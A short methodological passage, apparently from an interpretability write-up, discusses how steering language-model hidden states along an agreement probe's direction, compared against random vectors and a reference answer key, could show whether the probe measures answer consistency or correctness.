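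The same distinction applies to a probe trained on agreement. None of these studies steered along such a probe's direction, but one could test this by sampling many answers to each question with and without steering. If steering made the answers more alike and random vectors of equal length did not, this would show that the state helps produce the spread in answers. It would also support reading the probe's score as a measure of that spread.

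If adding a vector to the hidden states makes the model's answers more alike, that would not support reading the probe's score as the chance of being right, because the vector could simply be sharpening the output probabilities, as a lower temperature does. The experimenter would also need to check the answers against a reference key and include questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong. On those questions, steering toward more agreement should make the model wrong more often.
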